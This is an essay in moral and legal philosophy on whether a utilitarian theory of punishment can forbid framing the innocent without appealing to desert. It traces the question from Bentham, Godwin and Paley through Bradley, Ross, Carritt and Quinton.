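# Can a utilitarian theory of punishment rule out punishing the innocent without appeal to desert?

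## The question and the terms it needs

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that judges acts, rules and institutions by the well-being they produce, counting everyone's equally. A utilitarian about punishment holds that the state is justified in fining, imprisoning or executing people only because doing so prevents crime and other harm. The most common objection is that punishing an innocent person might sometimes be the best way to prevent harm. Utilitarians have mostly replied that such punishments spread fear and distrust, and so do more harm than good. Whether that reply is good enough depends on what it has to show.

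Philosophers usually argue about the objection through a story. A standard version comes from Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Rioters demand a culprit for a crime whose perpetrator is unknown, and threaten bloody revenge on one section of the community unless one is found. A judge sees no way to stop them except to frame an innocent person and have him executed. Foot then supposes that the mob holds five hostages, so that executing one person would save five.

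Her paper was about abortion, and the judge appears in it beside the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose between a track with five men at work on it and a track with one. The numbers are the same, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most are appalled at the idea of framing anybody. Perhaps the corruption of justice explains the difference. To test this, Foot changed the story so that a private individual kills the innocent man and passes him off as the criminal, and found the idea still horrifying. (Her variant takes away the corrupt judge. It leaves the other damage that a killing and a lie can do once people find out.)

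Foot explained that the driver will injure someone whatever he does, and so should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would injure one person to aid others. The duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid. She used the same distinction to explain why doctors may not kill a man to make a serum from his body, even if it would save several patients. Nobody in the serum story proposes to punish anyone, which suggests that the wrong in the mob case may not depend on a theory of punishment. Foot's explanation does not rest on what the victim deserves, and she declined to conclude that injuring one person to aid others is always wrong, whatever the balance of good and evil.

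### What the utilitarian test counts

Act utilitarianism, the plainest form of the theory, is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative produces more total well-being. On this view, the past matters only through its effects on the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that, for a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of what it will do to people, and having promised adds nothing by itself. Likewise, the fact that a man committed murder last year matters to an act utilitarian only so far as hanging or sparing him changes what happens next. Rule utilitarians apply the standard to rules, and hold that an act is right if it is permitted by the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being.

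The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) defines legal punishment as something that a person or body claiming authority imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, intending both to burden and to condemn. A tax also burdens people, but nobody levies it for that purpose, and a parking ticket carries little condemnation. The word "supposed" lets the definition cover the man in the mob case, whom the public believes to be guilty. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form, used an equally broad definition. In his *The Rationale of Punishment* (1830), punishment responds to an act that appears to have taken place, and whether it really did "is not material". Some philosophers would reserve the word "punishment" for the guilty and call the hanging something else, but the judge would still face the same decision.

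Direct harm is what the punished person and those close to him suffer, such as his execution and the loss to his wife and children. Indirect harm is any further damage the punishment does to society, such as fear, distrust of courts, weaker deterrence and officials who have become used to lying. The distinction follows Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), which separated the harm an act does to identifiable people from the alarm and danger it spreads through the community.

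With these terms the utilitarian test fits on one line: punish only if the benefit exceeds the direct harm plus the indirect harm. In symbols,

$$B > D + I.$$

Bentham held that all punishment is an evil, and that the state should use it only so far as it promises to prevent a greater one. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient to justify a punishment, because a utilitarian must also prefer any less burdensome means to the same end. In Foot's story, no such means exists.

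In the mob case, the hanging saves five lives. The direct harm is the man's death and his family's grief. If every life counts the same, the hanging fails the test only when the grief and the indirect harm $I$ are together at least as bad as the loss of four lives. Lasting distrust of a country's courts could easily be that bad, but a lie that nobody ever discovers might do very little of that damage. Whether the hanging passes the test therefore depends on the size of $I$.

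The test does not depend on whether the man did it. Bentham's list of the cases in which the state ought not to punish already leaves out innocence. He names four: there is no mischief to prevent, punishment cannot prevent it, punishment would cause more mischief than it prevented, or a less harmful measure would prevent it. In the mob case there is a massacre to prevent and only the hanging will prevent it, so a judge who follows Bentham can refuse only on the ground that the hanging would cause more mischief than it prevented.

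*Innocence Lost*, a 2017 article in the journal *Law and Philosophy*, concludes from this that if punishing the innocent does enough good, utilitarianism cannot object to it or distinguish it from punishing the guilty. That is true when the good is large enough, but a person's innocence can affect whether it is. Framing a bystander leaves the real murderer at large and unreformed, and it frightens people who thought that obeying the law would keep them safe. A utilitarian can count these effects, but the test does not allow innocence to count as a reason in its own right, one that would still weigh against the hanging if punishing a guilty man would produce the same balance of good and harm.

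### Desert, guilt and honest mistakes

Desert supplies a reason of that kind. It is the idea that a wrongdoer merits punishment because of the wrong done, whether or not the punishment does any good. Philosophers who base a theory of punishment on desert are called retributivists. The mob case requires only a weaker claim, negative retributivism, which is the view that punishment is permissible only if it is deserved, but that desert alone does not require it. A judge who holds this view can refuse the mob without estimating how many people would lose faith in the courts, because the man does not deserve punishment and so no one may punish him.

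Guilt is different from desert. To be legally guilty is to have broken a law. A statute that lets courts punish only lawbreakers depends on guilt, not on what lawbreakers merit, and a utilitarian may support it purely for its effects. Someone else may hold that people have a right against punishment until they forfeit it by doing wrong. That view also protects the innocent, without requiring that the guilty suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014, revised November 2026) suggests that negative retributivists would avoid a contradiction by appealing to forfeiture instead of desert, since saying that people deserve something implies a reason to give it to them. Limits on the severity of punishment are harder to explain without desert, but a theory that does not use desert can still offer substantial reasons not to punish the innocent.

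The objection concerns officials who punish someone they know is innocent. Mistaken convictions are a separate problem. Any court that relies on fallible witnesses and judges will sometimes convict innocent people it believes guilty, and a state could avoid this risk only by never punishing anyone. Everyone who wants criminal courts, including those who believe in desert, accepts some of this risk. How much to accept is a question about the standard of proof, meaning how probable guilt must be before a court may convict.

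Being punished knowingly and being punished by mistake may feel the same to an innocent prisoner, and the direct harm in the utilitarian's sum can be the same. But officials who knowingly punish an innocent person have to invent or suppress evidence, keep their helpers quiet and deceive the public, and this conduct causes much of the indirect harm. The wording of the retributive principle has also changed on this point. The 2020 version of the same encyclopedia entry called it impermissible to punish the innocent intentionally. The 2026 version forbids punishment in the absence of desert, so even an honest mistake breaches it.

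### The inconsistent triad

A handout for a 2012 philosophy of law course, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 18: Rawls, “Two Concepts of Rules”*, reduces the dispute to three propositions:

1. The state ought to act so as to maximise welfare.
2. The state ought never to punish a person it knows to be innocent.
3. Maximising welfare will sometimes require the state to punish a person it knows to be innocent.

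Each claim is plausible alone, but they cannot all be true. If the state ought to maximise welfare, and doing so sometimes requires punishing someone it knows to be innocent, then the state sometimes ought to punish such a person, which contradicts the claim that it never ought to.

The prohibition on punishing the innocent rests on more than an instinctive reaction. In *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, a forthcoming article that takes Foot's story as representative of the objection, Byas finds several things wrong with giving in to the rioters. It sacrifices one person as a mere means to other people's benefit. It lets the rioters' bloodlust settle what the judge ought to do. It also uses the criminal law, which exists to respond to murder, to commit murder. None of these complaints is stated in terms of desert, though a retributivist could endorse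 them all.

Critics of utilitarianism keep the prohibition on punishing the innocent and reject the duty to maximise utility, while some utilitarians reluctantly give up the prohibition. A more popular response is to deny that the two ever conflict, on the ground that the indirect harm of punishing an innocent person always outweighs the benefits. The claim that such punishment "sometimes" maximises utility may mean that such cases occur or only that they could.

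Danaher (2011), in *The Problem of Punishing the Innocent*, observes that the objection requires only that a case in which utilitarianism favors punishing an innocent person be possible. A utilitarian theory would then have to give acceptable results in every possible world, and Danaher doubts that ethics should demand so much. He prefers to ask what is likely to happen in the actual world. Drawing on the philosopher Howard Simmons, he adds that a reader who really believed everything stipulated in a far-fetched case might feel less sure that the judge should refuse to punish the innocent person. It is fair to doubt how far we should trust our reactions to strange cases, but act utilitarians must still answer the objection because their theory applies to every act, likely or unlikely.

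### Three ways to rule out a punishment

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "rule out", which can mean at least three things.

A utilitarian may rule out the hanging *in practice* by showing that in realistic conditions it never does more good than the alternatives. This is an empirical claim that depends on how often such secrets leak, how much a scandal damages the courts, and whether a mob that gets its way comes back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* objects that these facts yield only a contingent prohibition, since an official may occasionally be skilled enough to cover up what he did.

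A utilitarian may also rule out the hanging *by rule*, by saying that judges ought to hold an exceptionless rule against punishing anyone they know to be innocent. An act utilitarian who says this has to separate the criterion of rightness, which settles what makes an act right, from the decision procedure, which is how people should decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy that the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers need not calculate forces while planning a shot. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that those who judge acts by their consequences should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. Act utilitarians can agree and still deny that rules help make an act right.

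A rule against framing innocent people could save lives overall. Suppose that of every ten occasions on which a judge feels certain that only a frame-up will save five hostages, he is right on one. On that occasion he saves four lives on balance, but on the other nine he kills a man for nothing. A judge who never frames anybody does better by five lives, even without counting indirect harms. The rule can therefore be the best one to hold even though breaking it would occasionally be the best thing to do. But when the frame-up would have worked, the act utilitarian has to say that the judge who kept to the rule acted wrongly, even though he was right to have the disposition that led him to keep to it.

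Finally, someone may rule out the hanging *in principle*, as wrong whatever its effects. Critics usually want this kind of prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their reply that arguments from improbability and from rules both leave the wrongness of punishing an innocent person dependent on its results. But a constraint that holds regardless of results looks deontological (a matter of duty rather than outcome), and a theory that includes it is no longer purely consequentialist. If the test is only $B > D + I$, then for any direct harm, however great, a critic can describe a case where the benefit is large enough and the indirect harm small enough to pass. A utilitarian could respond by changing what the test counts as harm, or by denying that anyone needs a prohibition this strong.

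Each proposed answer must be tested against all three demands, because meeting one does not guarantee meeting the others. Evidence that frame-ups nearly always come to light would largely meet the demand in practice and lend some support to the rule, but it would not help rule out punishing the innocent in principle. Proof that judges cannot identify the exceptions would support the rule but would not show that there are no exceptions. The same demands apply to theories of desert. A retributivist who would hang the innocent man to save a million people has not ruled out the hanging in principle either.

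## Bentham, Godwin and Paley on punishing the innocent, 1775–1830

The reply that frame-ups do more harm than good depends on an account of how harm spreads from a victim to people who never met him. Bentham gave one in "Of the Consequences of a Mischievous Act", a chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He called all the bad effects of an act its "mischief" and divided them into primary and secondary mischief. Primary mischief falls on the victim and anyone who suffers because the victim does. Secondary mischief extends to the whole community or another large group whose members can't be individually identified. It consists of alarm, the pain of fearing a similar harm, and danger, the real chance of suffering one.

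### Alarm and danger

In Bentham's example, a robber stops you on the road and takes your money. You suffer from the loss and from fear of what he might do if you refuse. Your creditor and your son, who each expected some of the money, go without, and you have to ask your father to make up part of the shortfall. Bentham calls these harms primary mischief. Then the news spreads through the neighbourhood and into the papers, and people who use the same road become afraid. They also face a greater risk, because one robbery gives other people the idea of committing another and may suggest that it is easy. If people know that the robber has escaped, punishment seems less certain. Bentham added that where robbers often escape, people rob without shame.

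The same steps apply to the mob case. Suppose first that everyone knows the judge has hanged an innocent man. His death and his family's grief are the primary mischief. The alarm can reach anyone in the country, since obeying the law no longer protects a person from hanging. There is also danger, because this judge may do it again, other judges may copy him, and other mobs have learned that threats work. Punishing the guilty, by contrast, alarms only people who are tempted to commit the same crime, and Bentham counted that alarm as a benefit because it restrains them.

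Bentham insisted that alarm and danger can exist without each other. A neighbourhood may be frightened by a report of a robbery that never happened, or stay calm because it doesn't know that robbers are on the way. Danger depends on what the person who did the act really intended and knew, while alarm depends on what he appears to have intended and known. If the judge in the mob case keeps his secret, the public believes he has convicted a murderer, so it feels no alarm and may even feel safer. It would be more alarmed by an honest judge whom it wrongly suspected of framing people.

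Secrecy also reduces the danger, though less completely. Few people can copy a judge if they don't know what he did, and punishment will seem more certain because the public thinks the murderer has hanged. But the murderer is still free and knows that someone else died for his crime, the judge's helpers know how he did it, and the judge may do it again. Bentham held that the secondary mischief is greatest when a person fully intends the harm and acts under no mistake. He thought a good motive does not cancel this mischief, because a motive that has led to one harmful act may lead to another, though a bad motive is more likely to do so.

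The risk of repetition is a weaker objection than it looks, because a second frame-up counts against the first only if the second would do more harm than good. If the judge could be relied on to frame people only when it saved lives overall, an act utilitarian would have no reason to regret his willingness to do it again. The danger has to be that he will misjudge the next case or grow less scrupulous.

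Bentham's scheme also separates framing from honest error. He said that an act has no secondary mischief at all if the person acted on a false belief that would have fully justified the act if true, and was not rash in believing it. A court that convicts an innocent man on strong but misleading evidence seems to fit this description. Bentham's claim is surely too strong, because people who learn that careful courts sometimes hang the wrong man have some reason to worry, though less than people who learn that courts knowingly hang innocent men.

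### Punishment that falls on the wrong person

Bentham took up the punishment of innocent people directly in Book IV of *The Rationale of Punishment*. He called it "mis-seated" punishment: there has been a real offence, the law rightly attaches a punishment to it, and the punishment falls on someone who had no part in the offence. *The Rationale of Punishment* lists four kinds, with examples from English law:

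- Vicarious punishment falls on a third person instead of the offender, as when the law made a suicide's wife and children suffer.
- Transitive punishment falls on someone connected with the offender as well as on the offender, as when children suffered for their parents' crimes.
- Collective punishment falls on a whole body of people, such as a town corporation, for what some of them did.
- Random punishment falls on a stranger, such as a buyer who lost both his money and his land because the seller had secretly committed a crime.

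Bentham was attacking penalties that the law imposed openly. None of those on his list requires anyone to pretend that an innocent person is guilty, so the list does not include concealed frame-ups.

Bentham's main complaint about mis-seated punishment, which falls on someone innocent, was that it is wasteful. *The Rationale of Punishment* calls it "so much evil expended in waste" when the state could have avoided it. It does not reform the offender, disable him from offending again or deter anybody, and it cannot even satisfy the victim's wish for revenge, unless the victim's mind is "more or less deranged".

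The claim that punishing an innocent person deters nobody is hard to defend, even on Bentham's own account of deterrence. According to *The Rationale of Punishment*, other people are deterred by the idea of the punishment and the expectation of something similar happening to them, not by the punishment itself. If they believe that a hanged man was a murderer, their idea is the same whether or not he was guilty. Sverdlik, in *Bentham’s Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780* (2025), reports that Bentham considered this effect on other people the most important property of a punishment, and that he favoured punishments that look more painful than they are. Since Bentham recommends managing appearances in this way, he cannot easily deny that a convincing frame-up can deter people. It can also satisfy the victim's family, as long as they are deceived. Bentham is right, however, that hanging the wrong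 man neither reforms nor disables the real murderer.

The judge in the mob case also wants to stop a massacre by giving the rioters what they demand. Bentham's list does not include this purpose, which is to prevent crimes without deterring, disabling or reforming the people who would commit them.

Bentham's second complaint concerned penalties that fell on offenders' families. He argued that the law needs a sufficient punishment for men with no wife or children, and that the same punishment would suffice for married men, so whatever the family suffers is superfluous. Such a penalty also arouses pity and turns people against the law. *The Rationale of Punishment* calls it "for the most part useless" and otherwise "mischievous" in this discussion of families, but Hanafy (2021), in *Bentham*, quotes the sentence as Bentham's verdict on punishing the innocent in general. The pity and the loss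 of respect for the law arise because everyone can see that the children did nothing, so the argument is strong against open cruelty to families but offers little protection to an innocent man whom everyone believes guilty. Even for families, Bentham made an exception in cases of rebellion.

### What "unavoidable" means

Bentham gave legislators two rules. The first permits mis-seated punishment where it is unavoidable. The second reads, "Where it is avoidable, mis-seated punishment ought in no case to be employed." This second rule is less absolute than it sounds, because its force depends on the meaning of "avoidable". *The Rationale of Punishment* points out that the state can always avoid punishing anyone if it is willing to let government and society perish. A punishment is therefore unavoidable when refraining from it would cause "preponderant inconvenience", meaning more evil than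 it would prevent.

With that definition substituted for the word, the rule is that legislators must never punish an innocent person unless refraining would do more harm than punishing. This is the same as the utilitarian test, which forbids the punishment when $B < D + I$ and permits it when $B > D + I$, so the rule gives the innocent no additional protection. Bentham accepted this. He wrote that when the balance favours the punishment, it not only may but ought to be introduced, and that a follower of utility who denied this would be close to contradicting himself.

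He then imagined an objector who says that punishing the guiltless violates one of the most fundamental principles of justice. He answered that people continually allude to such principles but nobody can find them written down, so they cannot overturn a rule stated in definite words. This is a poor answer, because "Never punish a person you know to be innocent" is definite, and the objector could have written it down.

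Bentham's other answer is more important. He argues that punishing an innocent person is contrary to utility when the state could refrain without greater harm, and "so is it in the case of the guilty likewise". If refraining would do greater harm, punishment is not contrary to utility in either case. This test protects guilty people from pointless suffering, which was a humane position in an age of frequent hangings. It also means that a guilty person's pain is as much of an evil as an innocent person's, and that enough benefit can outweigh either.

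It is uncertain how far these are Bentham's own words. He wrote most of the manuscripts between 1776 and 1778, then put them aside. His Swiss disciple Étienne Dumont edited them and published them in French in 1811. Richard Smith produced the English book of 1830, partly by translating Dumont back into English. Sverdlik notes that most of the surviving manuscripts are in Smith's hand, and that Bentham seems to have had no significant role in the English edition. The opening of Book IV also refers to a discussion of "sensibility" in another work, probably the *Introduction*, so that passage may date from after 1778. Still, the reasoning follows directly from the principle of utility, and if an editor wrote it, a sympathetic utilitarian had accepted the conclusion by 1830 at the latest.

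Bentham denied that the conclusion would matter much in practice. He said that punishing the innocent is avoidable whenever the state can punish the guilty sufficiently without it. He also made the factual claim that, wherever one can tell the innocent from the guilty, the innocent need not suffer, apart from the harm that punishing an offender does to his family and creditors. Neither statement covers the mob case, where the threat is immediate. The judge knows that this man is innocent but not who is guilty, so he cannot punish the murderer instead.

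Bentham came close to accepting the deliberate punishment of innocent people when he discussed reprisals in war. If an enemy breaks the rules of war and the people responsible are out of reach, an army may imprison or even kill innocent subjects of the enemy state. *The Rationale of Punishment* calls this power "justified by necessity", as a way to prevent further violations. The innocent suffer even though everyone involved can tell them from the guilty. Bentham said that this was not strictly vicarious punishment, since the reprisals work on the enemy sovereign through his compassion or his fear of losing his people's loyalty, but the prisoners are still the ones who die. He also asked that they suffer as little as the purpose allows, and that the reprisals be publicized as widely as possible. This is the case where he most clearly accepted harming innocent people on purpose, and the plan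 depends on everybody knowing about it.

His treatment of collective punishment is more cautious. *The Rationale of Punishment* accepts it only if the state cannot punish the guilty without the innocent, and only if their combined suffering is not a greater evil than the punishment is worth. Bentham thought the first condition easy to check and left the second to "vague conjecture". When Parliament punished corrupt voters in the borough of New Shoreham by extending the vote to a large surrounding district, it diluted the votes of honest townsmen too. Considered as a punishment of those townsmen, Bentham said, the measure failed the first condition, because Parliament could tell them from the guilty and had in fact done so. (He praised it warmly as a constitutional reform.)

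Any penal system harms some innocent people. Imprisoning a man hurts his wife and may ruin his creditors. *The Rationale of Punishment* tells judges to count this suffering, reduce it where they can, and even shorten the sentence of a man whose family will suffer with him. But this suffering cannot by itself be a reason not to punish, since legislators would then have to give up punishment altogether.

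Bentham was willing to define punishment so that the wife's suffering would not count, since nobody aims at it, but he called the matter "a question of words". Whether a harm is called punishment does not affect how strong the reason is to avoid it. Bentham's own definition of punishment was broad enough to cover a person who did not commit the act. These remarks already count against the argument, which Anthony Quinton made famous in the 1950s, that "punishing the innocent" is a contradiction in terms.

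### Godwin accepts the conclusion and Paley refuses it

The radical political philosopher William Godwin reached Bentham's conclusion by attacking desert. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he argued that every human action has causes that make it inevitable, so an assassin can no more help committing a murder than his dagger can. Godwin thought we rightly disapprove of the assassin more than the dagger, because the assassin is more dangerous and harder to change, and because what drove him to kill once may drive him to kill again. But he held that no one deserves to suffer for what is past, because "there is no such thing as desert", and that punishing someone only for the past is as unreasonable as Xerxes having the sea whipped.

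Having rejected desert, Godwin judged punishment only by its effects. He held that it is right to inflict suffering wherever one can clearly show that it will produce a surplus of good, whether or not the person has done anything wrong. He wrote, "An innocent man is the proper subject of it, if it tend to good." He thought that only the same reason could justify making a guilty man suffer. Critics would later say that utilitarianism implies this view. Godwin gave the plainest statement of it in the period, and he offered it as a conclusion of his own argument.

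In a later version of the same chapter, in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, Godwin kept the sentence about the innocent man but restricted the word "punishment" to pain inflicted to prevent future harm on a person "convicted of past injurious action". The restriction does not help the innocent, because Godwin still allowed people to inflict the suffering under another name, and a man whom a court has framed has been convicted in any case.

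Godwin did not advocate framing innocent people. He distrusted nearly all coercion, which he thought set a person's fears against his understanding, and he doubted that any of the usual purposes of punishment could justify it. He would have demanded a great deal of proof before agreeing that a hanging did more good than harm. But these objections apply equally to punishing the guilty and the innocent.

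William Paley based his utilitarianism on religion. He held that God wills human happiness, so we can learn what God requires by asking what promotes happiness. Liberty Fund's *Paley's Moral Philosophy* describes how Cambridge adopted his *Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) as a textbook, which shaped educated opinion well into the nineteenth century. In the *Principles*, Paley attacked the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent man to suffer. He thought the maxim was false if "better" means better for the public, and that courts should be more willing to convict. Later writers explicitly calculated how many wrongful convictions a utilitarian should accept in exchange for more rightful ones.

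Paley firmly distinguished accepting such errors from framing someone. He did not contend that even the humblest subject's life or safety should ever "be knowingly sacrificed", and he added that "no end of punishment can ever require that" (quoted in a footnote to the historian Frederick Rosen's *Utilitarianism and the Punishment of the Innocent*, 1997). He may have meant that knowingly sacrificing a person never in fact serves the purposes of punishment. That is a claim about effects, and a single successful frame-up would refute it. Or he may have meant that nobody may do it whatever the effects, which is a prohibition that utility does not supply.

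Bentham's analysis would give Paley some utilitarian support. Convicting an innocent person by mistake causes less alarm and danger than framing one, so a utilitarian can tolerate some mistakes and still condemn framing. As before, this support weakens when nobody discovers the framing.

In the 1830s, the Cambridge geologist Adam Sedgwick said it would be easy to show that Paley's attack on the maxim was wrong on Paley's own principles. He added that the attack contradicted the moral feelings of mankind, "and this is quite enough to condemn it". Sedgwick was writing about people convicted by mistake, but later critics made the same appeal to moral feeling about the mob case.

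### Did later critics invent the charge?

Rosen's article, subtitled "The Origins of a False Doctrine", rejected the claim that utilitarianism allows, and sometimes requires, punishing the innocent. He traced the claim to the British Idealists, a school of late nineteenth-century philosophers who rejected utilitarianism, and to A. C. Ewing's 1929 book on punishment. He argued that these writers reduced the utilitarian theory of punishment to deterrence alone, found that deterrence might call for punishing innocent people, and then brought in retribution to prevent it. Rosen (2003), in *Classical Utilitarianism from Hume to Mill*, repeated the argument in revised form and maintained that Bentham never seriously considered punishing the innocent, because punishment follows the breaking of a law and so implies guilt.

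Sverdlik, who published a history in 2012 of the objection that utilitarianism permits punishing the innocent, writes in a note to *The Permissibility of Deterrence* that the objection does not occur in Kant and that others developed it much later. Rosen remarks that Kant feared utilitarians would let the guilty go unpunished or punish them too little. Binder and Smith (2000), in *Framed*, observe that critics cite no passage in which the founders of the utilitarian theory of punishment endorse framing innocent people or deceiving the public. They argue that Bentham's commitments rule out both. He wanted legislatures to publish formal rules, judges to apply them faithfully, and the public to be able to examine official decisions and the reasons for them. A judge who secretly fabricated evidence would violate these requirements. Even Bentham's defence of reprisals fits their account, because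 he insists there on publicity.

But Bentham did consider whether to punish innocent people, and devoted Book IV of *The Rationale of Punishment* to the question. He imagined an objector who appeals to justice, and replied that utility treats guilty and innocent alike. He also said that punishment can fall on someone other than the person who did the act, which is hard to reconcile with Rosen's claim that punishment implies guilt. Rosen could answer that Book IV is about forfeited estates and fined corporations, and that it contains no frame-ups. This is true, and it means that later critics devised the frame-up as a test, but the principle they were testing was already in print.

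Godwin is a greater difficulty for the thesis. His sentence about the innocent man appeared more than eighty years before F. H. Bradley's *Ethical Studies* (1876), where Rosen finds one of the strongest early statements of the charge. Rosen admits that his book virtually ignores Godwin. Rosen might reply that Godwin was discussing sacrifice for the general happiness and not punishment, since Godwin treats these as separate topics. But the distinction would make no difference to the innocent man who is hanged, and Bentham had already dismissed arguments of this kind as verbal. *Framed* also contends that only modern writers turned utility into a standard for individual conduct. Godwin counts against this too, because he wrote about when it is right that "I should inflict suffering", which concerns the conduct of an individual and not a legislature.

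Rosen's more philosophical argument is that Bentham relied on secondary principles, justified by utility, to guide practice, rather than applying the principle of utility directly to each case. One of these principles requires punishments to be proportionate to the harm that crimes do, so an act that does no harm is not a crime and should not be punished. This is a good objection to laws that punish harmless acts, such as the laws against homosexuality that Rosen mentions. It does not protect the innocent man in the mob case, because somebody has committed a murder. Proportion determines how severely the state should punish the murder, but choosing whom to punish requires a further principle. Rosen concludes only that punishing the innocent would "generally be excluded", which critics of utilitarianism can accept.

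Hanafy accepts that Bentham's reply depends on adding up pains, including the pain of general insecurity, and looks elsewhere in Bentham's work for a firmer limit. In old age Bentham worried that "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" might excuse a majority for ruining a minority. He imagined a community of 4,001 people in which 2,001 take everything from the other 2,000 and enslave them. He judged that total happiness would fall, because people can suffer more than they can enjoy. Hanafy points out that this does not settle what to do when 4,000 people would gain by sacrificing one, and therefore builds on Bentham's statement that each individual has an equal right to happiness. On this view, the state must treat each person's chance of pursuing happiness as equally valuable, so it may punish only people who have injured others.

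This would rule out the hanging in principle, but it goes well beyond what Bentham held. He defended reprisals against innocent prisoners, which a person who believed this principle could not do. Hanafy applies the principle to a case in which an official could stop a racist mob from killing many black people by framing one black man for rape. The people whom the mob would kill have injured nobody either, and they will lose every chance of happiness if the official does nothing. Hanafy replies that the official should stop the mob, but in such a case the official has no other way to stop it. To show that equality forbids the hanging, Hanafy needs a reason why it is worse for the state to kill one innocent person than to let a mob kill several. Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to aid them would provide one, but Bentham's sum of pleasures and pains does not.

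## Concealed frame-ups, and answers from definition and from the design of institutions, 1876–1959

Bentham's objections to punishing the innocent apply to penalties the law imposes openly. Later critics of utilitarianism gradually developed a harder case, the concealed frame-up, in which officials punish someone they know is innocent but everyone else believes is guilty.

### From Bradley to Carritt

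F. H. Bradley wrote in *Ethical Studies* (1876) that ordinary people believe in a necessary connection between punishment and guilt. In their view we pay the penalty "because we owe it, and for no other reason", and punishing for any other reason is "a crying injustice". (MirzaeiGhazi (2024), in *Punishment Moralism*, quotes the passage as a statement of the "vulgar view" and does not assume that Bradley held it himself.)

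Bradley's illustration, which Rosen reprints in *Utilitarianism and the Punishment of the Innocent*, was a west-country sportsman who used to tie his dogs to a gate and thrash them before the day's hunting, and again at intervals during the day. Bradley thought nobody in his senses would call this punishment, "yet it was good utilitarian punishment". The dogs had done nothing wrong, and the thrashing was meant to improve their own behaviour later. The example raises the question whether punishment requires an offence, but it involves no deception and no audience to deter.

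Rosen also traced the objection to Ewing's *The Morality of Punishment* (1929). Ewing thought of himself as continuing Bentham's work. He had first planned to call the book *The Morality of Punishment and Reward*, because Bentham believed the two subjects belonged together.

W. D. Ross described the frame-up plainly in an article from the same year, *The Ethics of Punishment*. He argued that for a utilitarian, punishing a criminal is no different in kind from quarantining travellers, since in both cases the state burdens someone for the good of the community. He then imagined a government that finds some crime widespread, cannot catch the criminals, and punishes innocent people "on the strength of manufactured evidence". The government could defend itself on the same general principle. Ross expected most people, including most who had thought about ethics, to revolt against a theory with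 that consequence.

Ross's own explanation of why punishing the innocent is wrong did not require a duty to make the guilty suffer, and he said he had no sense of such a duty. He thought that a murderer, by failing to respect another person's right to life, loses most of his own right to life. The community may then kill him, punish him less severely or spare him, as the general interest requires. A man who has respected other people's rights keeps his own, so the state has a duty not to punish him. Ross added that a legal system is a promise to the public that people who do not commit the forbidden acts will not be punished.

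But these were "prima facie" duties, which hold unless a stronger one outweighs them. Ross allowed that it might be right to punish an innocent man "that the whole nation perish not". He and a utilitarian could therefore agree that an official was right to do so in an extreme case, but they would disagree about what the official had done. Ross would say the official had overridden a duty of justice, while the utilitarian would say he had merely chosen the larger of two benefits.

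E. F. Carritt's *Ethical and Political Thinking* (1947) gives the version of the frame-up case that later philosophers answered, and Rawls quotes it in full in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). Carritt supposed that a very cruel kind of crime had become common and that the police could catch none of the criminals. It might then be highly expedient to hang an innocent man as an example, if officials could frame the charge so well that he was "universally thought guilty". Carritt noted that the hanging would fall short of an ideal utilitarian punishment in one respect, because the victim was less likely than a real felon to commit such a crime in future, so killing him would prevent less crime.

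### Why concealment defeats the charge of waste

Bentham called punishing the wrong person a waste partly because he thought it deters nobody. To see when this is true, consider someone who is tempted to commit the crime. Suppose he thinks he has a chance $p$ of suffering the penalty if he commits it and a chance $q$ of suffering it if he doesn't, and let $S$ stand for how bad the penalty is. The threat then gives him a reason to obey the law of size

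$$(p-q)S.$$

Hanging innocent people openly and at random raises $q$ and leaves $p$ unchanged, so it weakens the reason to obey. Bentham was right about cases like that. In Carritt's case, $p$ is close to zero before the trial because nobody has been caught. The frame-up raises $p$, since people now think the police can find those who commit such crimes, and leaves $q$ unchanged, because nobody suspects that innocent men hang. Hanging a real culprit would have changed $p$ and $q$ in the same way. The man who committed the crime knows that the police caught the wrong person, but in a crime wave the other criminals don't know this.

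Exposing the frame-up would reverse all this. People would lose faith in the police and grow more afraid of being hanged for nothing, so the same act can deter well before it is exposed and badly afterward.

As long as the frame-up stays secret, hanging an innocent man does almost as well on the utilitarian test as hanging a guilty one. In his mainly utilitarian 1958 article *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment*, Benn called deterrence the strongest utilitarian argument for having punishment at all. If deterrence alone is enough to justify hanging a murderer, it may be enough to justify hanging the innocent man in Carritt's example.

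J. D. Mabbott had already made a general argument of this kind in his 1939 article "Punishment". Utilitarians often said that a judge who breaks a rule, or a person who breaks a promise, also weakens a valuable system. Mabbott replied that the damage comes from people learning of the breach, so one can always answer the argument with "Keep it dark". Flew (1954), in *The Justification of Punishment*, thought this reply too hasty. He argued that although one breach may stay secret, it is almost impossible to be sure that it will, and that a large number, which builds up from single cases, will not.

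That is a good argument against a habit of framing people. It is weaker against a judge who will do it once, because his act contributes to a cumulative effect only if other officials are doing the same. Flew conceded that arguments that depend on how often secrets leak cannot show that utilitarian principles never justify an exception to a useful rule. He added that a utilitarian might accept this with some pride and tell everyone else to reform their moral convictions.

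### Whether the word "punishment" settles the matter

Anthony Quinton's article "On Punishment" (1954) offered utilitarians a reply that does not depend on estimating the risk of leaks or scandals. Quinton agreed with retributivists that only the guilty can be punished, but he denied that this is a moral claim. In a passage that Benn quotes, he called the retributivist thesis "an account of the meaning of the word 'punishment'". On this view, a utilitarian theory of punishment is about when it is justified to make people suffer for offences they have committed. Carritt's man has committed no offence, so whatever the officials do to him is not punishment, and no theory of punishment can justify punishing him.

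Benn pointed to a similar oddity in the law, which grants "a free pardon" to a convicted man who later turns out to be innocent, even though a pardon implies guilt.

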